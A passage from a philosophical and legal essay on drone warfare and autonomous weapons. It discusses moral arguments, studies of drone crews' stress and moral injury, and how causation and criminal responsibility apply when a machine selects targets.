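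The second premise is clearly true of a crew in Nevada. It is less true of the pilots of small attack drones in Ukraine, who often work within range of enemy fire. The third premise is more open to dispute because it depends on facts about particular aircraft and missions. If a Reaper's crew are more likely than an F-16's pilot to mistake a farmer for a fighter, the duty no longer applies. Strawser thinks the facts support the premise. *The Moral Case for Drones* (2012) reports his view that drone strikes also kill fewer innocent civilians than other forms of attack. That would strengthen the argument, but the argument only requires that drones do no worse.

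The duty to use drones holds only "other things being equal", and only for the side whose cause is just. It does not permit an aggressor to use drones or any other weapon, and it does not permit a strike that would be wrong if a pilot flew it. A blog post also called *Moral Predators* objects that drone killings outside any judicial oversight fail Strawser's own condition about justice. That may well be a good objection to some killing programmes, but it would apply equally if the same agency sent piloted aircraft.

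Strawser sees drones as one more step in a very old process of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", as quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). If spears, longbows and artillery were acceptable, he sees no reason why drones should not be. Some people extend this reasoning to autonomous weapons, but they would have to defend the third premise again for a machine that picks the target.

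### The objection from one-sided risk

The best-known objection predates Strawser's paper and comes from the legal scholar Paul Kahn's *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Kahn asks why soldiers may kill each other at all, since most enemy soldiers have done nothing to deserve death and many are conscripts. His answer is that soldiers on each side threaten those on the other, so all of them act in something like self-defence. A side that makes itself completely safe loses that justification. Its actions then look more like policing, and police may shoot someone only for a reason that applies to that individual, not for the uniform they wear.

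Kahn's case is strongest for someone like a conscript asleep in a barracks, in a country that cannot hit back. The conscript is no danger to the crew in Nevada or to anyone on their side. Kahn also worries that the weaker side, unable to reach any soldiers, will have more reason to attack civilians.

One reply to Kahn is that people may defend others as well as themselves. A fighter who is setting up an ambush can't hurt the Reaper crew, but he can hurt the patrol coming down the road, and the crew may kill him to protect it. Much of what Reaper crews did in Afghanistan was protection of this kind. Kahn's argument then applies only to campaigns in which the stronger side has nobody at risk anywhere and is protecting nobody else.

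Those who think that a legitimate target must be liable to attack go further. For them, the target must be responsible for an unjust threat, but it doesn't matter whom the target is threatening. Strawser takes this view and adds that a just side has no obligation to fight fair. Leveringhaus gives the example of a hostage taker who is about to kill a child. I expect most readers to agree that a police marksman may shoot him without first stepping into the line of fire. But many conscripts are not obviously liable to attack, so someone who defends drones this way may have to accept that much ordinary killing in war is unjustified, whatever the weapon.

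Kahn's argument also covers far more than drones. In the air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, NATO's pilots were aboard their aircraft, but they mostly flew too high for the defences to reach them, and none died in combat. A submarine crew firing cruise missiles at a country without a navy are about as safe as a Reaper crew. *RPA Ethics*, in Small Wars Journal, argues that many concerns about remotely piloted aircraft are really criticisms of war, and often of air war in particular.

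Leveringhaus accepts that states owe it to their soldiers to reduce the risks they run, but he still asks how a society can justify imposing the burdens of war on other people while shielding itself from them. He also wonders whether informal restraints, such as the reluctance to shoot a soldier caught defenceless, can survive once the two sides no longer share any danger. These are good questions about wars between very unequal enemies, but they have little bearing on replacement, because the Reaper crew are already safe and letting software choose the target would hardly make them safer.

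### Whether distance makes killing easy

Another worry is that people kill more readily from far away. Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, argues that distance removes both the fear of being killed and the reluctance to kill. As evidence of this reluctance, he cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. He also notes that 90% of the 27,574 muskets left on the field after the Battle of Gettysburg were still loaded. Sharkey concedes that critics have attacked Marshall's methods. The muskets are weak evidence too, since some of the soldiers who dropped them may have been shot before they could fire.

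In 2010 Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est made stronger claims about drone crews in particular, describing them as "cubicle warriors" who aim at blips on a screen without being fully conscious that the blips are people. Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer who had flown both F-16s and armed drones, objected in *Distance in War* that such claims were mostly guesswork. He interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from thirteen squadrons, all of whom had killed people remotely.

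Nearly three quarters of them reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, and about a third reported a negative one. Often the same strike produced both positive and negative emotions, such as satisfaction at having helped soldiers on the ground and regret at having taken a life. All of them rejected the comparison with video games. One had zoomed in on the body of a man the crew had just killed and could not talk at home that night. A few days later, this person began thinking about a child growing up without a father, and after two weeks sought help.

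After their first remote kill, 37% of crew with no earlier combat or flying experience reported negative emotions, compared with 10% of former fighter and bomber pilots. One might expect the opposite if remote control numbed people, because the first group had never fought in any other way. The gap may partly reflect that the former pilots were already used to combat, and partly the kind of person who becomes a fighter pilot.

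British crews have said similar things. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes someone who had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper and was surprised that the physical reactions were the same, including the dry mouth and the sick feeling in the stomach. A sensor operator described watching a prisoner's beheading, unable to intervene. One explanation is that crews see their targets through a camera. *The Distance Paradox*, also about British Reaper crews, discusses a "visual intimacy" that can make targets human again to the people watching them.

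Campo found little support for that explanation. Crew who had followed a target for a long time before the strike reacted much like crew who had not, and high-definition video made no difference. Crew reacted most strongly when friendly troops were in danger, or when a strike harmed civilians or nearly did.

Campo's study is limited because he relied on what people told a fellow officer about themselves and had no comparison group. He says he cannot tell whether drone crews are more or less affected than other aircrew or snipers.

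### Stress and moral injury

Larger studies have measured how many drone operators have symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, with a response rate of 49%. In the survey, 4.3% met the symptom criteria for PTSD, compared with published estimates of 10 to 18% for troops returning from deployment. *By the Numbers* (Center for Deployment Psychology, 2019) gives 6.15% from a later study of Air Force crews.

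*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers, of whom 2,856 had worked as drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, the operators' estimated risk was 34% lower. However, only some of the Army's drones carried missiles, so many of these operators may never have fired at anyone.

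Pilots who fly inside their aircraft are a better comparison, because they do similar work at less distance, but the results conflict. *Drone Personnel* (2017) cites a study by Otto and Webber that covered 709 drone pilots and found no significant difference in diagnoses between the two groups. It also cites a survey in which 5% of 670 drone pilots were at high risk of PTSD, compared with 1% of 751 pilots of inhabited aircraft. The survey counted symptoms rather than diagnoses, and pilots may have reasons not to tell a doctor about their symptoms. Stigma may give drone pilots an additional reason. Air Force Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that in 2013 other troops nicknamed a proposed medal for drone operators the "Nintendo Medal". The eleven people interviewed for *A PlayStation mentality to killing* (2024), who included scholars,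 a therapist and military personnel, also suggested that distance from the battlefield made stigma more likely.

Evidence from outside the United States is limited. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found no clinical PTSD among 41 Israeli operators, but all were volunteers in a small community where people might recognise one another's answers.

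These rates are weak evidence of how easy it is to kill. PTSD is mostly a response to threat, so operators whom nobody is shooting at could have a low rate without being callous, or a high rate without being reluctant to fire. Some of the strain has nothing to do with killing. Chappelle and colleagues found that operators who worked more than fifty hours a week, or had spent more than two years in the post, were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD.

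*Moral injury* is more relevant here. Braun (2026), in *Moral injury in modern warfare*, describes it as suffering that centres on the violation of deeply held moral expectations, whereas PTSD centres on fear. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) studied about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft. They found that moral injury was most closely linked to events that involved non-combatants or left the person feeling responsible. They give no overall rate, so their study does not show how common moral injury is. But crews who feel this way probably did not see the people on their screens as mere blips.

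Only experiments can separate the effect of distance from the effects of everything else about the job, and nobody can run them with human victims. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) asked students to test a fake machine that seemed to crush ladybirds but didn't harm them. Some students sat beside the machine, while others worked it from another room over a video link. Each had to kill at least two insects and could kill up to ten. Among the 205 students who believed the machine was real, those in the other room felt less bad about the killing, averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.91 for those beside the machine. They also killed slightly more insects beyond the minimum, 4.96 on average compared with 4.37, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

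In an earlier experiment with the same method, the students in the other room did kill significantly more ladybirds. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that it made no significant difference whether they believed the machine was in another room or another state. If that is right, being out of the room matters, and extra distance adds little. Both experiments differ greatly from war, since students crushing ladybirds have no enemy, no orders and no comrades to protect.

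The evidence counts against the strong claim that remote crews don't grasp that they are killing people. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that distance takes away some of the discomfort that might otherwise make a person hesitate. Comparing how often remote and on-board crews fire in the same situation would settle the matter, but none of these studies does so. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study the mental health of drone pilots, but an expert told DefenseScoop (2025) that the research would cover an early kind of drone warfare and would probably miss the short-range fighting seen in Ukraine.

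### What the operator can still do

Leveringhaus and Giacca write that under remote control, the operator carries out the central steps of the kill chain. A Reaper's camera can't show who is inside a house, and the intelligence may be wrong. But at least two people are looking at the target when the weapon leaves the aircraft, and one of them has been checking for anyone nearby it might hurt.

Crew members can also refuse to strike. About 4% of Campo's interviewees (four or five people) had taken steps to avoid having to kill. Half had told their superiors, and the rest had quietly arranged to be elsewhere. Another twenty-two had no general objection to killing, but described an occasion when someone had directed them to strike and something did not feel right about the target or the area around it. They stopped to work out what was going on, and then recommended or demanded something other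 than an immediate attack.

All twenty-two believed that civilians would almost certainly have been hurt, or property wrecked, if they had done as they were told. Nobody can check that now, and people are probably more willing to describe a strike they prevented than one they should have prevented but didn't. But their accounts are good evidence that a crew thousands of miles away can do what the F-15E officer did over Serbia, and can do it before a missile is launched.

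## Whether the human decision still causes the killing

When a Reaper crew decide to attack a vehicle, release the missile and guide it in, their decision clearly causes the deaths. Suppose a commander activates a weapon at noon and instructs it to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley. At three o'clock it destroys one, killing the soldiers inside. Many people feel that the commander's decision is less closely connected to these deaths than the crew's decision is to the deaths in the vehicle, and that this is part of what is wrong with replacing soldiers.

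"Weaker" could mean several things here:

- The deaths might have happened whatever the commander decided.
- The decision might settle that somebody dies, but not who.
- The commander might be less able to foresee what will happen.
- More steps, or more people, might come between the decision and the deaths.
- Another agent might come between them and make a choice of its own.

The link between a decision and a killing can be weak in one of these ways and strong in the others. Someone who fires blindly into a crowd doesn't choose who dies, but can easily foresee that someone will. A general may know exactly which building an order will destroy, even if the order passes through six officers before anyone fires.

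### Ten tanks

In one hypothetical case, ten enemy tanks stand in an otherwise empty valley. An operator selects tank 7 on her screen and fires a missile at it. The missile has a 90% chance of destroying its target, and if it fails, it hits nothing. In a second case, a commander releases a weapon that picks one of the ten tanks at random and attacks it, with the same chance of success.

The weapon has a 0.1 chance of picking tank 7 and a 0.9 chance of destroying whatever it picks, so its chance of destroying tank 7 is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance is the same for every other tank.

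| Chance of destroying | Operator fires at tank 7 | Commander releases the weapon | Nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| some tank | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| tank 7 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| tank 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Ten chances of 0.09 add up to 0.9. Letting the machine pick has spread the danger over ten tanks without reducing it.

In both versions, the human decision raises the chance of a strike from 0 to 0.9, so whether there is a strike at all depends on that decision equally. The fate of a particular tank depends on it too. If the weapon destroys tank 7, that tank would have survived if the commander had not released the weapon, and the same is true of the operator. Lawyers call this the *but-for* test, because the result would not have occurred but for the decision.

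The commander gave tank 7 only a 9% chance of being destroyed, but this does not reduce the commander's part in causing its destruction to 9%. Similarly, if a gunman fires one bullet into a crowd of a hundred and kills someone, nobody considers him less of a murderer because each person had at most a 1% chance of dying.

A result stops depending on a decision when something else would have brought it about anyway. Suppose another unit is sending a similar weapon into the valley whatever the commander does. The chance that both weapons fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance of destroying at least one tank is 0.99 if the commander joins in and 0.9 if not. The decision now adds only 0.09. A second human gunner would reduce the effect of the operator's decision in the same way. In both cases the decision matters less because there is spare firepower, whoever or whatever selects the targets.

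Autonomy does weaken the link between the decision and the identity of the victim. In the operator's case, tank 7 burned rather than tank 3 because she picked tank 7, and if she had picked tank 3, it would probably have burned instead. The commander's decision doesn't explain why one tank burned rather than the other. The philosopher of science James Woodward illustrates this kind of difference with a radio. The on-off switch and the tuning dial both affect what comes out of the speaker, but only the dial determines which station plays. The operator's choice among ten tanks is like the dial, while the commander's decision is like the switch.

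Random selection is a simplification, because real targeting software follows rules. Suppose the programmers told it to attack the vehicle with the hottest engine, and tank 7's is hottest because it has been running all morning. Then the weapon had a 0.9 chance of destroying tank 7 and the other nine were never in danger, although a commander who knew nothing about the engines would have estimated each tank's chance of being destroyed at 0.09. Here, which tank is attacked depends on a human decision, because the weapon might have attacked tank 3 if the programmers had written "nearest vehicle first".

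The power to determine which tank is attacked has moved from the operator, who knew about the valley, to people who may never have heard of it. The commander knows about the valley but lacks that power. Separating the power from the knowledge seems a more serious loss than the drop from 0.9 to 0.09, though it is partly reversible. A commander who knew the selection rule and had a thermal image of the valley could predict that the weapon would attack tank 7, and could call off the release if there was a reason to spare that tank.

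### Macro-choice, micro-choice and the mortar shell

Leveringhaus calls these two levels of choice the *macro-choice* and the *micro-choice*. In his example, a programmer called Tam sets a weapon to find and kill enemy combatants. Tam's choice of that category is the macro-choice. The machine has some leeway within the category, and its choice of a particular target is the micro-choice. It may attack Combatant 1 and leave Combatants 2 and 3 alone, perhaps for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. In the valley, the commander makes the macro-choice of tanks, and the machine makes the micro-choice of tank 7.

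People who complain that a machine decides who lives and who dies are therefore wrong about the macro-choice, which a human made. They have a point about the micro-choice, but Leveringhaus doubts that it matters much. In his example, an artillery operator fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell may kill any of the soldiers there, or none, and we may never know why it killed one man and not the man next to him, beyond bad luck. Leveringhaus is answering an argument about dignity, but the comparison works at least as well for causation. If ten soldiers are near the position and the shell has a 9% chance of killing each of them, the gunner has no more control over who dies than the commander has over which tank burns. Armies have used mortars for centuries, and few people deny that the gunner's decision causes the deaths.

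The comparison with a mortar is good, but it fits some autonomous weapons much better than others. A mortar shell usually lands within a minute or so, at a place where somebody has reported soldiers, whereas a weapon that searches a valley all afternoon may kill a tank crew who were thirty miles away when the commander released it. The difference is one of degree. A commander can make the weapon more like a mortar by tightening its limits, for example by confining it to one field for ten minutes, and gunners sometimes shell a crossroads at night to stop anyone from using it.

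Where a shell lands within its usual spread also doesn't depend on what the people there look like. Targeting software, however, responds to features of its targets, so its errors can form a pattern. If buses with rear engines resemble tanks on a heat sensor, the weapon may attack buses in every valley where it operates, whereas a shell hits a bus only when the bus happens to be near the target. The same sensitivity can steer a weapon away from a bus, which no ordinary shell can do. The micro-choice therefore has a moral importance that the scatter of a shell doesn't have, even if the machine understands nothing about it.

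Leveringhaus and Giacca describe an arrangement that would leave most of the judgement to a person. The operator assesses the mission beforehand, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be proportionate, and then gives the robot the information it needs. Such a robot would resemble a very sophisticated precision-guided weapon. However, they doubt that a robot could complete a complex mission without departing from the operator's assessments, because battlefield circumstances keep changing. If a commander sends a robot at noon to destroy a group of tanks, the crews of four may have surrendered by three o'clock, and refugees may be sheltering behind two others. The commander's decision would still cause the strike, but the reasons that justified it at noon might no longer apply.

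### What the commander can foresee

Suppose a bus drives through the valley. The software mistakes the bus for a tank one time in five, and when it does, it has eleven vehicles to pick from. The chance that it destroys the bus is 1/5 × 1/11 × 0.9, or about 0.016. A commander who releases the weapon once can reasonably expect it not to destroy the bus.

If the army releases such weapons fifty times in similar valleys, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance of destroying at least one bus is 1 − (1 − 0.0164)^50, or about 0.56. Each commander can truthfully say that the deaths were unlikely, but the people who decided to use the weapon in all these valleys cannot, because they were more likely than not to destroy a bus. The deaths a policy will cause can therefore be easy to foresee even when each individual death is hard to foresee.

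The operator is looking at the bus when she decides, whereas the commander knows only an error rate. These numbers don't show that the commander foresees less in every respect, though, because a tired operator with a poor picture might mistake buses for tanks more than one time in five.

Testers can measure an error rate if the test conditions resemble those of the battle. Leveringhaus describes an error that is harder to measure, in which a child throws a rock at a robot during an occupation and the robot's learning software comes to treat children in general as threats. Testers would have no figure for this in advance because they wouldn't have thought to test for it. He concludes that using an inherently unpredictable weapon is reckless in most of the places where states have recently fought, though perhaps not in very remote ones. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) likewise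 argues that using unpredictable weapons, even self-learning ones, may be morally acceptable under some restricted conditions.

A killing tends to be less foreseeable when a machine selects the target, but how much less depends on the weapon, the place and the length of the mission.

### More steps, fewer people

Leveringhaus warned in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons mini-series* that a long causal chain can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody has done enough towards a war crime to be criminally responsible for it. Replacing soldiers with robots adds mechanical steps to the chain, but it is less clear that it adds people between the commander and the death.

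In an ordinary attack on the valley, the commander might give an order to a squadron leader, who passes it to a tank commander, who tells a gunner to fire. Suppose each of the three has a 95% chance of carrying out the order, and the gunner's shot has a 90% chance of destroying the tank. The chance that the commander's decision leads to a destroyed tank is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.77. With the autonomous weapon, it is 0.9. By this measure, replacing the soldiers strengthens the link between the commander and the killing, because the result no longer depends on other people's cooperation.

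The extra people are mostly further back in the chain, such as the programmers, the testers and those who labelled the pictures used to train the software. Their contributions can be hard to separate, and Leveringhaus's worry about long chains applies to them. But large teams also design ordinary missiles. The designers of an autonomous weapon differ in that their choices help to determine which vehicle it attacks.

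### When another agent steps in

The kind of step that comes between the human decision and the killing may matter more than the number of steps. The classic account is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They imagine someone who drops a lighted cigarette in dry bracken. If an ordinary breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, that person caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. Roughly, their rule is that the causal chain between the first person and the harm breaks when a second person exploits the situation the first person created, through a free, deliberate and informed act.

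Hart and Honoré make exceptions for a second person who acts under duress or by mistake, whose act doesn't break the causal chain. A commander is still responsible when a soldier obeys an order, but they explain this differently. The commander is responsible for giving the soldier a reason to act, which is not the same as causing harm in the way a cigarette causes a fire.

If an autonomous weapon resembles the stranger with the petrol rather than the breeze, it might seem to relieve the commander of responsibility. This would follow only if intervening agents have the moral weight that the rule suggests, and the philosopher Helen Frowe argues that they don't.

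Adam Hosein proposes that a person is less responsible for a harm the more free agents come between that person and the harm. He uses this to explain why civilians who make weapons for an unjust war are generally not liable to defensive killing. Frowe replies with two cases in which ten people find a small fire in a house, know that the owner is trapped inside, and decide to make the fire bigger. In one case they stand in a line and pass logs to the person at the front, who throws them on the fire. In the other they stand in a circle and each of them throws logs on directly. On Hosein's view, the person at the back of the line is less responsible than she would be in the circle, because nine people act after her. Frowe finds it incredible that her responsibility could depend on how the group arranged themselves.

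One could answer that the ten are acting together, and that intervening agents still matter when people are not part of a common plan. Frowe therefore imagines a man who plans to tell the Nazi authorities that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman. He would take no part in the raid, and many officials would have to act before anyone killed her. Frowe argues that she may still kill him if that is the only way to save her life.

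In her view, when an intervening agent seems to reduce someone's responsibility, this is usually because the person was less able to foresee the harm. A shop assistant who sells a gun knows less about what will happen than a friend who lends one to a robber for a robbery. But adding agents doesn't necessarily make a harm less foreseeable, just as four relay runners may be more likely to get a baton to the finishing line than one exhausted runner.

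Frowe's argument concerns who is liable to defensive killing, so lawyers can still say that the stranger with the petrol caused the forest fire. But the line and the circle are hard to answer. If she is right, critics of autonomous weapons gain little by showing that the machine is an agent between the commander and the death. They would need to show that the commander could not foresee the death, which depends on the weapon and where the commander sends it.

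### A weapon or an agent

Even without Frowe's criticism, the rule about intervening agents creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks that the machine breaks the causal chain. If the machine is not an agent, then its selection of tank 7 is a complicated physical process that the commander started, and it breaks the chain no more than the breeze did. If it is an agent, and its choice is free, deliberate and informed, then it is no longer a mere weapon, and an army that sent it into the valley would be giving orders to someone.

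Spadaro observes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine of superior responsibility, under which commanders answer for their subordinates, presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a subordinate is different from controlling a weapon, even an autonomous one. It is hard to treat the machine as an agent in order to excuse the commander while treating it as equipment for every other purpose.

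Perhaps the machine is something in between. Leveringhaus says that autonomous weapons have "artificial agency" because they interact with their surroundings and cause changes in them. Hart and Honoré's rule requires a much fuller kind of agency. A guard dog also interacts with its surroundings and decides, in some sense, whether to bite a person's arm or leg. If a man sets the dog on his neighbour, nobody thinks that the dog's choice of the leg stops the man from being the cause of the injury.

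The other way to argue that the weapon breaks the causal chain is to appeal to coincidence. Hart and Honoré hold that extraordinary coincidences can break causal chains, as agents can. Their coincidences include cases where a man knocks someone down and a falling tree happens to kill the victim where he lies. A freak electrical fault that sent the weapon out of the valley to attack a hospital might count as such a coincidence, but so might a freak fault in an ordinary guided bomb. When the weapon selects one tank out of ten, the selection is not a coincidence, because the weapon is doing what its designers built it to do and what the commander released it to do.

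### The start button

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) uses a thought experiment about a car factory to defend the view that the machine is not an agent. The factory is fully automatic except that a person has to press a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing. Instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that differs from the blueprint. The person who pressed the button neither planned nor foresaw this.

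Calderonio argues that the robots changed the design by executing a program that allowed them to adapt, not by deciding to, and that they would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button. He applies this reasoning to a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The commander could have left the weapon off and knew, at least in general terms, that it might make mistakes. The activation therefore contains "the last relevant will" that contributed to the death.

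One objection is that people also respond to triggers. Calderonio answers that someone whose alarm clock goes off can stay in bed, whereas the factory cannot ignore the button. If the programmers added an instruction that made the factory refuse at random, he says, the refusal would express their will and not the machine's. He also rejects a comparison with children, whose parents stop being responsible for them when they grow up, because he thinks an AI system never outgrows its need for someone to start it.

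The need for a button is a poor test of agency. A soldier who waited in barracks for an order would still be an agent, and a mechanical clock would not become one by winding itself. Calderonio's answer about the alarm clock is better because it concerns the ability to refuse, but then the button matters little to the argument.

His point about the last human will is more useful, and it doesn't require a theory of agency. Many decisions pass the but-for test, including the decision of the commander's parents to have a child. Releasing the weapon differs from the others because it is the last time a person chose whether there would be an attack. The argument is weaker when the person made that choice long ago. Someone may have switched on a border gun nine years before it killed anyone and since retired, and several later officers may have decided to leave it on. Their decisions also help explain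 the death.

Knowing who made the last decision also doesn't settle how much of what followed to attribute to that person. Calderonio concedes that the person at the button may not be entirely responsible for the improvised car, and says that his argument narrows the responsibility gap without necessarily closing it. Unlike a commander whose weapon destroys a tank as he intended, one whose weapon has learned to attack children has caused their deaths in a way he may have had no reason to imagine.

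### Doing, allowing and autonomising

The philosopher Linda Eggert wonders whether our usual moral categories are adequate for cases like these. Many philosophers distinguish *doing* harm, such as pushing a child into a pond, from *allowing* it, such as walking past a drowning child. Most people think doing harm is harder to justify. Eggert suggests that we might add a third category, *autonomising*, for handing a machine the decision about whether to harm someone and whom to harm. Autonomising might have the same moral weight as doing harm, but the term would still separate what we do from what happens, as talk of allowing harm does.

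Eggert's reason is that such machines seem to have a kind of autonomy but no duties. If an autonomous weapon kills a passer-by, the death doesn't seem to be mere bad luck, as it would be if the wind had set a trolley moving and the trolley had hit him. But the machine has not violated a duty, because it cannot have one. Usually we can say that the people who designed or activated it violated theirs. She considers the possibility that some machines act so independently that nobody can trace the harm back to a human violation of duty.

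Eggert suggests autonomising as a new category but doesn't work out a theory of it, and it is hard to tell what the category would add. Releasing a weapon that will probably destroy a tank and might destroy a bus looks like an ordinary case of doing something dangerous. We already judge such acts by asking, for example, how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and whether the person had a good enough reason. We can judge a farmer who lets a bull loose in a field with a public footpath in the same way, without a new category. To show that autonomising is distinct, Eggert would need a case in which two people impose the same foreseeable risk for the same reason, and it matters morally that one of them does it through a machine that selects its victim.

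Eggert anticipates the objection that nothing here is mysterious because humans design the algorithms. She replies that being able to hold a human accountable doesn't settle which principles the machine should follow, or whether they are the same as ours. This is a fair point about how to program the machine, but it does little to show that the commander's causal link to the death is of a new kind.

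### Who performs the attack in criminal law

Lawyers separate a person's act from the person's state of mind. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the person who uses an autonomous weapon in an attack always performs the act of attacking, even when the weapon fails and hits an unintended target.

Gaeta first considers whether the machine could be the one who acts. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy thinks it could, because he regards an act as a physical performance, whether or not anyone willed it. On his view, any movement of a machine is an act, even if a human controls it remotely. This view is so broad that it would make the Reaper an actor alongside its crew. The traditional theory requires a bodily movement that comes from a person's will, which a machine lacks. Gaeta adds that the idea of a machine committing a crime is, for now, a matter of theoretical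 debate.

Her argument about the user depends on how the law defines the crimes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians consists of directing an attack in circumstances where civilians are its object. Lawyers call this a *conduct crime* because nobody has to die for it to be committed. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a similar offence as a *result crime*, which requires death or serious injury, so a prosecutor must also prove that the attack caused the harm.

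Suppose that the commander's weapon malfunctions and attacks the bus, which is carrying civilians. Gaeta would say that the commander directed the attack, although an algorithm identified and selected the vehicle. The malfunction does not change what the commander did, any more than it would if a conventional missile had gone astray. It matters only for judging what the commander knew and intended, and so for assigning blame.

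The claim that the commander directs the attack seems right for a weapon that strikes soon after its release, but it becomes less convincing the longer the weapon stays out. If the weapon destroys three tanks during the afternoon and a bus at five o'clock, calling this one attack stretches the word to cover hours of searching and a series of unconnected targets. If these were four attacks, the commander directed the last one without knowing that it was taking place.

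Gaeta disagrees about state responsibility with another lawyer, Bérénice Boutin, who has claimed that when a weapon has a degree of autonomous agency, the link to human conduct may be too weak for the attack to count as conduct of the state. Boutin would solve this problem by treating the weapon as operating under the state's direction and control. Gaeta thinks the problem doesn't arise, because a state answers for what its armed forces do, and when soldiers attack with an autonomous weapon, it is the soldiers who attack. Her reading fits the existing rules well, which is fortunate, since states would have a strong incentive to buy autonomous weapons if they could disown attacks in which the weapon had selected the target.

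### The people who wrote the program

Programmers are a harder case because they finish their work long before the attack and may know nothing about it. Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, asks when they could count as having caused a war crime. Under the but-for test, a person causes a harm if it would not have happened without their action. This works when someone shoots a person in the chest. With autonomous weapons, it counts too many people as causes, since the attack on the bus might not have happened without the programmers, the data labellers, the commander or the camera supplier.

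Courts and legal scholars have therefore added tests. The American Model Penal Code treats a cause as "proximate" when the result was foreseeable. Under a German theory, the test is whether conduct of that type generally produces results of that type. Other theories require the harm to fall within a risk that the person knew about or should have known about. Under another, the test is whether an intervening event happened by chance or can be traced to what the accused did.

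For the bus, these tests would often give the same result. If the programmers used a method they knew would confuse buses with tanks, they could foresee the result, which fell within the risk they had created. If someone else mislabelled the pictures and they had no way of knowing, Bo thinks the error probably isn't attributable to them. If the enemy fooled the sensor by disguising the bus, attribution depends on whether the programmers could have foreseen the trick and protected the weapon against it. Her own proposal adds a limit based on people's jobs, so programmers causally control the risks they could understand and foresee only if preventing those risks was part of their work.

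These tests are only partly about causation. Foreseeability normally belongs to the question of fault, and Bo acknowledges that several of the theories include fault in the test for causation. When a court finds that a programmer's work was too remote from the deaths, it may be finding that the programmer could not have been expected to foresee them. This fits Frowe's claim that foreseeability explains much of what we attribute to intervening agents.

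Gaeta is more doubtful about charging programmers with war crimes. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime on weapons that could be used in any war or none. Bo replies in effect that some programmers update the software or adjust its targeting during a war, and that their control over what the weapon does can continue after they finish programming it.

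So far, prosecutors dealing with self-driving cars have concentrated on the user. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver, but only the driver was charged. Gaeta describes a similar outcome after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. A court convicted the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car. If prosecutors treat weapons the same way, they will prosecute the commander who decided to strike in the valley, and rarely the people whose rule determined that the strike would hit the bus.

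## The lost chance to refuse or reconsider

Even if the commander's decision at noon fully causes the deaths at three o'clock, replacing the gunner has deprived the soldiers in the tank of the chance that a gunner would decide not to fire at them. Leveringhaus bases his main objection to autonomous weapons on that chance, and calls the objection the *argument from human agency*.

### The argument step by step

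Leveringhaus and Giacca wrote in 2014 that mercy, pity or sheer abhorrence sometimes stops a soldier from pulling the trigger, whereas an autonomous weapon will shoot if someone has programmed it to. Leveringhaus developed this into a full argument with four steps in his 2016 book and restated it in his 2022 chapter.

1. A soldier who has orders to kill a lawful target can refuse, or can change his or her mind at the last moment.
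2. An out-of-the-loop weapon that has selected a target will attack it. Nobody can revise the decision to kill.
3. Sparing someone can be morally better than killing them, even when killing them is permissible.
4. Replacing the soldier with the weapon therefore loses something of moral value, and anyone who does so needs a strong justification.

The argument applies even if the machine makes no decisions of its own. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016), Leveringhaus describes such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers have made. He objects that the machine, unlike a person, can't hold back when the time comes to act on those decisions.

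In the 2022 chapter he writes that human agency "consists in refusing to carry out an order". Taken literally, this is too narrow, because a soldier who obeys an order also exercises agency. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes a better formulation from the journal article, that the machine lacks "the ability to do otherwise". A soldier who shoots could have held fire, so shooting was a choice.

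The third step is the main moral claim. Writing for the ICRC, Leveringhaus argues that because human life is valuable and a decision to kill is so grave, people should keep the opportunity to reconsider it, even when the law allows them to go ahead. He doesn't think they should always use that opportunity, since someone who declines to shoot a hostage taker about to kill a child has made a terrible mistake.

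### Naked soldiers

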